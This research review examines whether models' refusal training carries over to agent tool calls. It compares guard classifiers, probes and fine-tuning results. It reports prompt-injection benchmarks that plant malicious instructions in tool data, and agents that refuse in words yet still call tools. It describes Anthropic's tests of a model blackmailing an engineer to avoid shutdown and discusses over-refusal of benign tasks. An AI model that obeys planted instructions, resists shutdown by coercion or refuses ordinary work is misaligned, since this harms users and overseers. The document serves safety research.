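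Values so far below 0.5 are a warning sign, and the method itself may produce them. Let $a$ be the average difference between the tool-risk group and the benign group, and $b$ the same for harmful content. If a fraction $w$ of the unsafe trajectories belongs to the first group, the shared direction is

$$m = w\,a + (1-w)\,b.$$

Removing $m$ leaves the parts $a'$ and $b'$, and since nothing of $m$ itself remains,

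$$w\,a' + (1-w)\,b' = 0.$$

So $a'$ and $b'$ must point in opposite directions, however similar $a$ and $b$ were. For example, if two groups of equal size have $a$ = (3, 1) and $b$ = (3, −1), the cosine between them is 0.8. Their average is (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. This argument is exact for differences in means, which Jiao and Anderson use in their main analysis, and other linear readouts would tend to behave similarly. The test therefore shows that the two risks differ in some way, but not that they have little in common. Reporting the transfer before the removal would show whether they do.

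The direction in the guards' output weights that raises "unsafe" over "safe" at the last layer aligned with the harmful-content direction well above chance, but with the tool-use direction only at about chance level. This fits the idea that these guards learned to report harm in messages. Jiao and Anderson note that this comparison describes the geometry and doesn't establish a cause.

### TACIT, a classifier on frozen internal states

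Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build TACIT, a guard that detects unsafe trajectories without writing a verdict. A general-purpose model reads the whole trajectory once, and a small classifier converts the model's internal states into a probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The model is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its parameters. The simplest version is a linear probe on one layer, with 5,121 trained parameters on Qwen3-4B. A multi-layer version combines selected dimensions from many layers.

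The six benchmarks contain 9,487 labelled trajectories, 3,996 of them unsafe. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class that it finds). About 52% of TraceSafe's trajectories are safe, so a guard that called all of them safe would have an F1 of 68% for the safe class and 0% for the unsafe class, giving a macro-F1 of 34%. Qwen3Guard scores 34.7% on TraceSafe because it flags less than 1% of the unsafe trajectories. Random guessing would score about 50%.

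The table gives averages over the six benchmarks in per cent. For the held-out scores, TACIT was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth. The guards are the released versions.

| System | Benchmarks used to train TACIT | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
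| TACIT, multi-layer on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT, linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT, multi-layer on Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The content guards do far better on prose. An earlier paper, *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports averages of 83.4% for Qwen3Guard-4B and 77.0% for LlamaGuard3-8B on seven benchmarks of harmful text. Part of the difference comes from the threshold at which the guards classify an input as unsafe. When Jiao and Anderson chose a new threshold for each benchmark, Qwen3Guard's average on trajectories rose from 38.4% to 54.4%, and its TraceSafe score rose from 34.7% to 64.9%. So its output carries some information about TraceSafe's unsafe trajectories as a whole, though it ranks the two schema edits no better than chance.

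TACIT's large lead depends on training with each benchmark's own labels. On held-out benchmarks, the best version beats AgentDoG by only 4.6 points, and the linear probe on Llama scores below AgentDoG. The TraceSafe result is the most revealing because the schema pairs come from that benchmark. The linear probe and the multi-layer version scored between 42% and 51% on TraceSafe, no better than guessing, when it was left out of the training data, and between 78% and 90% when it was included. The model's states contained the information in both cases, but a classifier that had learned what counts as unsafe from the other five benchmarks didn't pick it up.

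The comparison leaves out some stronger competitors, including *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a newer version of the best guard in the table. Jiao and Anderson also exclude general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, arguing that the results would depend on the prompt. In TraceSafe, such models consistently did better than specialised guards.

They also fully fine-tuned the same two models on the same training data to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The fine-tuned Qwen averaged 84.2% and the fine-tuned Llama 85.8%, so the frozen multi-layer version was two points better on one and slightly worse on the other. That is impressive for a method that doesn't change the model. However, the multi-layer version combines classifiers chosen from a large set of candidates, and the plain probe was about four points behind fine-tuning. Applying the multi-layer version to the fine-tuned models raised the averages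 to 86.5% and 87.0%.

On TraceSafe itself, full fine-tuning beat the frozen multi-layer version, by 89.6% to 86.5% for Qwen and by 95.0% to 89.6% for Llama. A model can therefore identify this kind of risk well in its output once it has been trained on labelled examples. The guards' failure thus looks more like a gap in their training than a barrier between internal states and output.

### From reading a record to refusing a call

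The main implication for harm learned from prose is that a model good at recognising harmful messages may still miss harmful calls. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. Performance on TraceSafe correlated at 0.79 with skill at handling structured data, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. They tested few models, and resisting a jailbreak is a different task from finding a risk in someone else's record, so the lack of correlation with jailbreak resistance is less surprising than it sounds.

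Rodríguez and colleagues' conversational harm direction transferred to tool use on AgentHarm, where the request usually states the harm. It might fail to flag an assistant that corrects a grade it was only asked to check. Jiao and Anderson's near-zero cosine makes this failure plausible but doesn't establish it, because their schema edits are too different from missing authorisation.

Their results also concern a model that reads a finished record, while refusal depends on the model that is about to act. They read the state after the final call, so it can't have influenced that call. Many of the trajectories also came from other models, including GPT-4o. They came closest to testing an acting model with AgentDojo, where they ran Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B as agents on office tasks, some with malicious instructions planted in the data. The agents carried out the planted task in 369 of 2,075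 trajectories. TACIT, built on the same two models, separated these from the rest with macro-F1 scores of 76.9% and 72.2% when trained with AgentDojo's labels, but only 56.2% and 46.3% when AgentDojo was held out. It may also have learned to spot the completed task, so these scores aren't evidence that the agents recognised the harm as they acted.

A high TACIT score can be a poor indicator of whether a tool call is authorised. In one trajectory, a patient asks an agent to help optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without confirming. The score is already 0.81 at the patient's request, before the agent has done anything, and rises only to 0.90 when the agent changes the settings. Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that a monitor with a fixed threshold would have intervened too early. The benchmarks label only whole trajectories, so a classifier trained on them can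 learn which requests tend to end badly instead of which calls break the rules.

Other work checks each step. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests guards that check individual tool calls before they run, and *Agent MechSuits* (2026) trains linear probes on a command-line agent's internal states during a task. Either approach could in principle stop the unauthorised grade correction, but might not catch an omission. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guards mostly look for forbidden actions and can miss obligations that an agent leaves unfulfilled. For example, if the university's rules require the assistant to notify a student whenever a grade changes, an assistant that makes an authorised correction and tells nobody has broken the rules, even though none of its calls were forbidden.

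## Fine-tuning on written refusals and its effect on tool calls

The most direct test of whether refusal learned in prose carries over to tool calls is to train a model only on written refusals and count its harmful calls before and after. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy did this with seven open-weight models in *Before Retrieval Begins*. After training, three made far fewer calls on harmful requests and nearly as many as before on harmless ones. The results for the other four are inconclusive, and even in the first three, a general reluctance to call tools could explain much of the change.

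### A single tool and a fixed web address

The models have 3 to 12 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Granite, Mistral and Qwen families. Each has one tool, which takes a web address and returns the page's text. Every request in the main experiments includes the address, so the model never has to search or choose a source.

The experiment has 296 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a benign version, based on harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark and real web pages on the same subjects. For example, a student might send the university's assistant a link to a page about forged transcripts. In the harmful version, the student asks it to open the page and use the content to explain how to forge one, and in the benign version, to summarise the key points. The model sees only the page's address until it makes the tool call.

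Nawal and colleagues use the term "tool admission" for the decision to make a tool call. A model admits a request if it emits a well-formed call to the tool, and they count any call on a harmful request as unsafe. This rule is strict, because fetching a page changes nothing outside the conversation. They acknowledge that such a call can be appropriate, for example in content moderation.

Fetching a page can still make a harmful answer more likely. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), the same team found that even pages arguing against a harmful behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. Answers averaged 2.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 when one message asked for both the page and the harmful answer, compared with 2.44 when the models fetched the page first and received the harmful question in the next message.

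### Harm after a call and harm without one

A model that doesn't fetch the page can still give a harmful answer from memory. The researchers therefore split the total harm into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call}).$$

Mistral-7B shows why an evaluation should also count harmful answers given without a tool call. It called a tool for only 23 of the 296 harmful requests (7.8%), and all 23 answers were harmful. Of its 273 answers without a call, 64.5% were also harmful. In total, about 67% of its answers were harmful (0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645). Counting only harm after calls would make Mistral-7B look like the safest of the seven models, even though it gave the third-highest share of harmful answers.

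The table gives the figures for all seven. The rates without a call are calculated from the published shares of all requests.

| Model | Harmful requests admitted (%) | Harmful answers after a call (%) | Harmful answers without a call (%) | Harmful answers overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 51.1 | 0 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 60.1 | 0 | 42.2 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 84.5 | 76.8 | 30 | 69.6 |
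| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 68.7 | 22 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 100 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 89.9 | 86.8 | 7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 78.2 | 4 | 55.7 |

Answers without a tool call add 11.2 percentage points to the average total, but only about 3 if we leave out Mistral-7B. A related study by the same team, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), covered ten models and seven languages. Only 2.0% of its 6,868 responses without a call were harmful.

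On average, 74.5% of the answers after a tool call were harmful. A model probably calls the tool most often on requests it is already likely to fulfil, so this figure doesn't show that fetching the page caused the harm. The figure also depends on a GPT-4o judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as harmful. With a threshold of 4, the average falls to 59.5%, mostly because the two Llama models gave many borderline answers.

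### The requested operation and the topic

To find out what makes a model withhold the call, Nawal and colleagues split 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a detail (such as "step by step"). They replaced the topic or operation with a neutral phrase, or deleted the detail, in every combination, keeping the address the same. The table shows the average admission across the seven models, in per cent, combining the versions with and without the detail.

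| | Neutral topic | Original topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral operation | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| Original operation | 72.3 | 57.6 |

The original operation lowers admission by 12.5 points with a neutral topic and by 25.6 points with the original topic, an average of 19. The original topic lowers admission by 1.6 points without the original operation and by 14.7 points with it, an average of 8. The detail has an average effect of 7 points.

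The operation had the largest average effect in six of the seven models and in three proprietary ones. A harmful topic doubles the effect of a harmful operation but makes almost no difference when the operation is harmless, as we would expect if the models respond to the harmfulness of the request as a whole. Mistral-7B is the exception, since the original operation raised its admission by 6 points from a very low level.

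The wording could also explain part of the effect. GPT-4o wrote the altered requests, often with verbs such as "describe", which may suit a tool for reading pages better than the original operations do. A control kept the harmful topics and addresses but asked for something protective, such as fact-checking. Six models admitted at least 99.7% of these requests, so neither the topic nor the address causes them to reject a request. The control doesn't separate the harmfulness of an operation from its wording, so the paper calls the 19 points a contrast between components.

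The operation was also reflected in the models' internal states. At the decision token, the direction from neutral to original operations pointed partly away from the direction for making a call, with cosines of −0.44 to −0.95. Removing the operation direction on new behaviours raised admission in four models by 2.0 to 9.5 points more than removing a random direction did. When the researchers chose the layer and measured the effect on the same requests, admission rose by 12.8 to 50.7 points in five models. Reusing the requests can inflate the effect, so the smaller figures are more reliable.

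### Refusing and calling in the same turn

Across the seven models, 33.6% of the calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The judge counted a refusal only if the model objected that the request was harmful or disallowed, not if it said it lacked the ability. These cases resemble the refuse-and-act cases in the GAP benchmark, but here the model writes the refusal in the same turn as the call, so it can't be reacting to the page the call returns.

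Written refusals also often failed to prevent a harmful answer. Mistral-Nemo made 266 calls, of which about 124 came with a refusal and about 231 led to a harmful answer. These two groups add up to more than 266, so they must overlap by at least about 89 calls, in which the model objected to the request, fetched the page anyway and then gave a harmful answer.

Nawal and colleagues next tested whether the internal signal for written refusal affects tool calls. They computed a strict refusal direction from responses without the tool, steered the model along it at the decision token, and subtracted the effect of steering along a random direction at the same strength.

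| Model | Calls with a written refusal (%) | Change in admission from steering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.7 | Inconclusive |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | −5.8 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 44.0 | −33.3 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 27.5 | Inconclusive |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | Inconclusive |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 46.6 | −71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2 | +11.9 |

Steering changed admission in all four models where the test could work. The other three results were inconclusive and don't show that refusal and calling are unrelated. In Llama 3.2 3B and Granite, the random direction alone had already pushed admission to its limit, and Mistral-7B made too few calls for a drop to be detectable.

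The changes are harder to interpret. If the same signal controlled both written refusals and calls, adding it should lower admission and subtracting it should raise it. However, the paper gives only one steering strength, which is negative, and doesn't say for each model whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction. They also chose the strengths separately for each model, so −71 and −6 aren't directly comparable. Steering may also have reduced calls of every kind, as strong steering did in *Behavior Beyond Text*, and the paper has no results for benign requests to check this.

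### Training on 80 written refusals

The training experiment avoids some of these problems because it changes the model much as developers do. The training data consisted of 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Eight short refusals were each used about ten times. The harmful requests didn't overlap with the 296 in the test. None of the examples contained a tool schema, tool call or tool output.

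The researchers trained all seven models the same way, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices while the original parameters stay fixed. Each model went through the 160 examples three times in batches of eight, for a total of 60 updates. The researchers ran this training once per model, with one random seed.

| Model | Harmful requests admitted before → after (%) | Change (points) | Benign requests admitted before → after (%) |
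|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 → 50.7 | −19.6 | 100 → 99.0 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 84.5 → 29.7 | −54.8 | 99.7 → 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 89.9 → 28.4 | −61.5 | 100 → 95.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 → 28.0 | −36.2 | 100 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 → 99.0 | +29.4 | 99.3 → 100 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 → 0 | −44.3 | 100 → 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 → 0 | −7.8 | 95.3 → 0 |

The evidence for transfer comes from the first three models. After fine-tuning on written refusals, with no tools in the training data, their harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points, while benign calls fell by no more than 5. This counts against the strict view that refusal is only a habit of prose.

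The other four results are inconclusive for different reasons:

- Llama 3.2 3B made far fewer harmful calls, but it also stopped calling the tool on nearly a fifth of the benign requests.
- Qwen2.5 7B began to repeat tool-call tokens. Its 99% admission therefore looks like damage from the training and says little about refusal.
- Granite stopped calling the tool altogether, so its zero harmful calls can't count as learned refusal.
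- Mistral-7B also stopped calling altogether, and with only 23 harmful calls to begin with, it could have shown little even if the training had worked.

Llama 3.1 8B's drop is the least impressive of the three. In another experiment in the paper, safety warnings in the system prompt and the tool's description lowered its admission rate by 16.2 points without any training. The baseline there was 81.1%, compared with 70.3% here, so the rate also varies considerably with the set-up. The same training prevented nearly three times as many harmful calls in Hermes-3, which Nous Research built on Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's own version may have had less to learn from additional written refusals, but one run of each model can't establish that.

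The effects of training and steering follow the same order in these three models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Hermes-3 to Mistral-Nemo. A shared refusal signal would explain this, but with only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The order also matches how often the models called the tool before training, which limits how much their call rates could drop.

### Learned refusal or fewer calls of every kind

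All 160 training examples, including the benign half, have prose as the correct output. The training might therefore have taught the models to answer in prose instead of calling tools, which would reduce harmful calls without any transfer of refusal. The excluded models make this more plausible. The same training eliminated benign calls in two models and noticeably reduced them in a third, so it may also have made the other models somewhat less likely to call tools in general.

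The high rates of benign calling are weaker evidence against this than they seem. Suppose each request produces some readiness to call, which follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation for harmful and benign requests, and the model calls whenever readiness is above zero. Hermes-3 initially called on 84.5% of harmful requests and 99.7% of benign ones, which puts the harmful average 1.02 standard deviations above zero and the benign average 2.75 above it. After training, the benign rate was 94.9%, which puts the benign average at 1.64, a fall of 1.11. If the harmful average fell by the same amount, it would end up just below zero, and the model would still call on 46% of harmful requests.

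A loss of readiness to call tools, unrelated to harm, would then explain 38 points of Hermes-3's 55-point drop and could explain the whole drop for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo. Mistral-Nemo's harmful average fell by 1.85, and an equal fall would take benign calls from 99.98% to the 95.9% the researchers measured. Real models may not follow this simple picture, and the figure for Hermes-3 depends on the single benign request it declined before training. But a moderate general reluctance would barely have shown in benign summaries, because they started so close to 100%.

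*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) provides direct evidence that refusals in training data can produce such a reluctance. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture that included public tool-use data, in which several hundred conversations contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Afterwards, the model made no call on 374 of 400 simple prompts where the original model had always made one. In 255 of these cases, its reply stated that it lacked the tool it had just received. Accuracy on one part of a standard function-calling benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals brought it back to 84.8%.

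This shows that training a model on written refusals can affect whether it calls a tool, without making it any more selective about harm. It isn't a repeat of the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, because these refusals concerned missing abilities and appeared in data about tools.

The mixture of examples also affects selectivity. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that three chat models trained only on refusals refused over 80% of benign prompts within ten updates, and two Qwen models did so within 30. Adding helpful answers restored some selectivity, but the best proportion differed between models. One model still refused 28.1% of benign prompts when 70% of its examples were benign, and 17.7% when 95% were. The collapses of Granite and Mistral-7B aren't surprising, given that half of the examples were benign and all seven models were trained with the same recipe.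 A different mixture might have made these two models usable as tests.

The kind of benign example matters too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained with around 22,000 generic benign examples still refused many harmless requests. Using 248 examples that shared wording with the harmful data gave a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The 80 benign examples in the tool experiment were generic, so the models may have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Testing them with summary requests wouldn't reveal this, because the dangerous subject appears at most in the address.

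Training a second copy of each model with the 80 refusals replaced by 80 more helpful answers, and everything else kept the same, would separate these explanations. If harmful calls fell as much in this copy, the cause would be training on prose without tools. If they fell only in the copy trained on refusals, the cause would be the refusals. Both copies should also be tested on the protective requests about harmful topics, which the researchers wrote but didn't use to test the trained models. If the copy trained on refusals still fetched pages for fact-checking and rejected the harmful requests, it would have learned to refuse harmful calls. Repeating the training with several seeds per model would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

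Nawal and colleagues instead propose comparing training on written refusals, training on the decision whether to call a tool, and training on both. That would show which method works best, but without the copy trained only on helpful answers, it would not show what caused the drop.

### The calls that remain

In the three models that kept making calls for benign requests, 28% to 51% of harmful requests still led to a call. Some of these harmful requests may be fairly mild. According to *Disentangling Language Effects*, which uses the same 296 behaviours, 80 of them ask for copyrighted text. Its ten models made calls for 88% of these in English, compared with 8% to 45% in the other categories, so copyright requests accounted for about half of the English calls.

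After training, Mistral-Nemo still fetched the page for 28.4% of requests and Hermes-3 for 29.7%. Copyright requests make up 27% of the test, so these models may have kept fetching the page for nearly all of them and stopped for almost everything else. If so, the overall rates greatly understate the change on dangerous requests. This is only a guess, because the results after training aren't broken down by category.

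Harm also may not fall as much as calls do. The researchers report no harm rates for the trained models, although their own decomposition shows why these are needed. A model that no longer fetches the page might answer from memory, as Mistral-7B did before training. Training on written refusals should make such answers less likely, but the paper doesn't give the trained models' refusal rates in conversation either, so we can't say how much of what they learned in prose carried over to calls.

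It is also unclear how far the results extend to other tools and models. A model might be more careful with a tool like `change_grade`, which alters a record and may not be as reversible as fetching a page. *Disentangling Language Effects* found that two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters admitted about a third of the harmful requests in English, and four proprietary ones admitted 21% to 49%. Larger models therefore make harmful calls too, but that study didn't train any. It also found that average admission rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in six other languages, so a reduction learned from English refusals might be smaller in those languages.

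### Written examples that explain the reasons

Anthropic has reported both a failure and a success from training on conversations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 used conversations without tools, and that this wasn't enough when the model acted through tools. Their tests give the model a goal, tools and an opportunity to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

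Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of declining opportunities for misconduct lowered its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. The most efficient data was very different from the tests and consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice without using tools. A small set of these conversations did as well as a set 28 times its size that was modelled on the tests and had lowered the rate to about 1%. When the researchers did not rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's principles for the model, the rate was 19%.

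Training on prose can therefore change how a model uses tools, at least in Anthropic's models and by Anthropic's own tests, but the effect depends heavily on what the prose says. Blackmail on the model's own initiative is a different failure from obeying a harmful request. Still, eight short stock refusals give little explanation, and refusals that explain what is wrong with each request might carry over to tool calls more selectively.

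Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions to some of their conversational training, without changing the users' requests or making the tools useful for them. Combined with more varied system prompts, this improved conduct in the tests somewhat faster. The same change would be easy to make to the 80 refusals. Training the model to write a refusal when the input includes a tool schema would lower the probability of a call when the model could make one.

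## Safety training on tool-use examples

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters on written refusals to prompts that included tools. Before training, the models refused 0% to 53% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. Afterward, they refused 80% to 89% of them, along with up to an eighth of the benign versions.

### Building tasks from behaviour chains

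Realistic harmful tasks are hard to produce in large numbers because a language model that invents them directly tends to write requests that suit no particular tool or omit details the tool needs. Zhang and colleagues started instead from abstract behaviour chains, sequences of one to five general capabilities such as "search the web" or "manage files". A language model proposed chains for 64 kinds of harm using a list of 42 capabilities, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 240. One chain for plagiarism consists of searching the web for valuable content, saving and altering it, and posting it without credit.

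The simulated environment has 86 tools, with several for each capability. A web search, for example, can use Google, Bing, Brave or Baidu. A chain of three steps with four possible tools at each step has 4³ = 64 versions. A language model wrote requests for a sample of such combinations.

Zhang and colleagues built the benign requests from the same chains. Without its harmful purpose, the plagiarism chain could become a request to find articles on a topic, save some notes and post a summary. They also added borderline cases, such as security testing, in which a sensitive operation has a legitimate purpose. Because harmful and benign requests share the same chains, the tools give little indication of whether to refuse. A model that learned to refuse whenever it saw certain tools would wrongly refuse many of the benign requests.

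A language model then checked that each request was harmful or benign as intended. Mistral Large, which refused almost nothing, tried to carry out the requests, exposing any missing details. It also produced the correct responses to the benign requests using the simulated tools, while Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals. The final set had 18,749 examples, including 4,010 ordinary tool-use examples from two public datasets. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 requests, and a majority accepted 93 of them.

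### Refusal and benign performance after training

The table shows AgentHarm results in per cent. The third column gives results for the untrained model when it was instructed to refuse harmful requests, as an alternative to training. The benign score measures how much of each benign task the model completed.

| Model | Harmful refused: untrained | Harmful refused: instruction only | Harmful refused: trained | Benign refused: before → after | Benign score: before → after |
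|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6 | 44.3 | 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary Small (8B) | 52.8 | 61.4 | 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

Training worked far better than the instruction in all three models. Ministral went from refusing none of the 176 harmful requests to refusing 140. A change of that size can't be chance, even with only 44 separate tasks.

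All three models refused more benign tasks after the training. Two of them still scored higher on benign tasks overall, probably because the training also included thousands of successful runs by a larger model. Qwen's average score on the benign tasks it didn't refuse rose from 53.4% to 68.1%. Gains like this can hide over-refusal in the overall score, so the refusal rate is a better measure of it.

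To see which examples mattered, Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen without parts of the data. Without the harmful examples, its refusals fell steeply and its harm score returned almost to its level before safety training. The safety gain therefore depends on the refusals, and practice with tools isn't enough by itself. Without the benign examples, Qwen refused more benign tasks and its benign score fell to about 35%.

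The training may have made the models better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, or just more likely to refuse. We can estimate this for Functionary with the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Hermes-3, this time assuming that the tendency to refuse varies across requests and that the model refuses when it exceeds zero. Before training, Functionary refused one benign request in 176, which puts the benign average 2.53 standard deviations below zero. After training it refused 12.5%, which puts the average 1.15 below zero, a rise of 1.38. The average for harmful requests started 0.07 above zero, so the same rise would bring it to 1.45 and produce a refusal rate of 93%, compared with the actual rate of 88.6%.

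A greater general readiness to refuse could therefore explain all of Functionary's improvement, although the estimate rests on a single benign refusal. This may not be a fault in the method, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that models recognise harm in tool use but need a stronger harm signal before they refuse. Training that only lowered this threshold would make models refuse many more harmful requests and a few more benign ones, as happened here.

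The results of combining the training with the instruction to refuse somewhat support this explanation. The instruction had almost no effect on untrained Ministral, but it raised the trained model's refusals from 79.5% to 88.6% on harmful tasks and from 2.8% to 18.2% on benign ones. In trained Qwen, it raised benign refusals from 5.7% to 29.0%. After training, many benign tasks seem to be close enough to the refusal threshold for a small push to cause a refusal. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that training too long led to over-refusal, and recommend about one pass through the data.

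### The missing comparison with chat-only data

None of this shows that chat-only data would have failed, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a copy of each model on the same refusals without tools. They point out that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini refused roughly 90% or more of the harmful chat requests in the AdvBench benchmark but less than 20% of AgentHarm's tasks. However, the two benchmarks contain different requests, so the gap may come from the requests as well as from the tools.

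A second test suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on the kind of request. ToolSword's malicious queries are mostly harmful requests for information, taken from earlier collections of attack questions and given to models with tools. Before additional training, Qwen refused 96.4% of them, compared with 21.6% of AgentHarm's tasks. Functionary refused 90.9% of the ToolSword queries and Ministral 58.2%. Training raised the ToolSword rates to between 98% and 100%, but each of these percentages matches a whole number out of 55, so Qwen improved by only one question.

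Qwen's and Functionary's original refusal training thus seems to have covered harmful questions well, even when tools were available, but harmful tasks much less well. This can't fully explain why models refuse less when they have tools, because Yu and colleagues kept the user's words the same and still saw more violations with tools. However, it suggests that some failures on AgentHarm would occur even if tool schemas had no effect on refusal.

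Some evidence also favours training without tools. Three of Nawal and colleagues' models made fewer harmful calls after training on written refusals, and Kutasov and colleagues got good results from training on conversations that gave ethical advice. A direct comparison would train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests and refusals, but include tool schemas in the input for only one. Both copies would need the same benign tool-use examples, since those affect how readily a model calls tools. If the copy trained without schemas refused nearly as many harmful tasks as the other, the content of *AgentAlign*'s examples would matter more than the tools in them.

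### Refusal as one of the tools

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) changes the form of refusal as well as the training data. Its method, MOSAIC, has the model write a plan and, optionally, a separate safety check. The model can then call an ordinary tool, give a written answer, or call a refusal tool that takes a justification and ends the run. This removes one obstacle to refusing in tool use, because the model can still refuse after it has opened a tool call.

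The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each task several times and the better attempts become more likely. The tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks, some harmful, some benign and some that a model can carry out either safely or unsafely. For each task, the model makes four attempts, and a second language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt $\tau_i$ then receives the reward

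$$R(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j),$$

where $P$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose that in response to the student's request, the assistant refuses at once in the first attempt, opens the student's record and then refuses in the second, and changes the grade in the other two. If the last two tie, the rewards are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1.5, so training favours the first two attempts, and the first most of all. A judge that scored each attempt separately might have given the first two the same mark because both end in a refusal. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long turns.

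Agarwal and colleagues tested three models on benchmarks that weren't in the training data. The table shows percentages before and after training. The refusal rates come from AgentHarm and the other columns from Agent Security Bench, which plants malicious instructions either in the user's prompt (direct attacks) or in a tool's output (indirect attacks).

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
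|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 55 → 42 | 40 → 33 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 29 | 46 → 43 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 19 → 28 | 28 → 39 | 78 → 91 |

Phi-4 is the best evidence that safety training on tool-use examples needn't teach a model to refuse tools in general. It refused 43% of benign tasks before training and less than half as many afterward. But it also refused fewer harmful tasks, and more attacks succeeded against it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the distance between the harmful and benign averages grew from 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations in Phi-4 and from 1.8 to 2.2 in Qwen2.5, but shrank from 2.2 to 2.0 in Qwen3. AgentHarm has so few separate tasks that these changes are too small to be strong evidence.

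Before training, Qwen2.5 7B already refused 74% of harmful tasks here, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 21.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. The token counts show that the untrained models were already writing safety checks, so they had probably received MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool. If so, the set-up accounts for most of the difference between 21.6% and the 87% refused after training, and the training added only 13 points.

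One ablation also suggests that judging a request before acting on it helps. Qwen2.5 trained with the refusal tool but without the separate check had a refusal rate of only 59%, lower than the untrained model's rate with the check. Replacing the pairwise comparisons with individual scores lowered the refusal rate less, to 79%. The results for SafeKeep also fit this explanation. However, Qwen3 wrote a separate check in only 0.1% of its turns after training and still refused 89% of harmful tasks, so its ordinary reasoning seems to have served the same purpose.

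MOSAIC's instructions also lowered the average harm scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 without any training, from 0.31 to 0.07 and from 0.11 to 0.06. With the instructions, however, the two models refused 19% and 24% of benign tasks, respectively. The harm scores are a better measure of the change than the reported refusal rates on harmful tasks, which rose from zero to over 90%. The zeros are hard to believe. Without the instructions, GPT-5 had a harm score of only 0.11 but scored 0.68 on benign tasks, so it must have avoided most of the harmful work somehow. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o refused nearly half of AgentHarm's tasks. Perhaps a refusal counted only if the model used the refusal tool, which it didn't have without the instructions.

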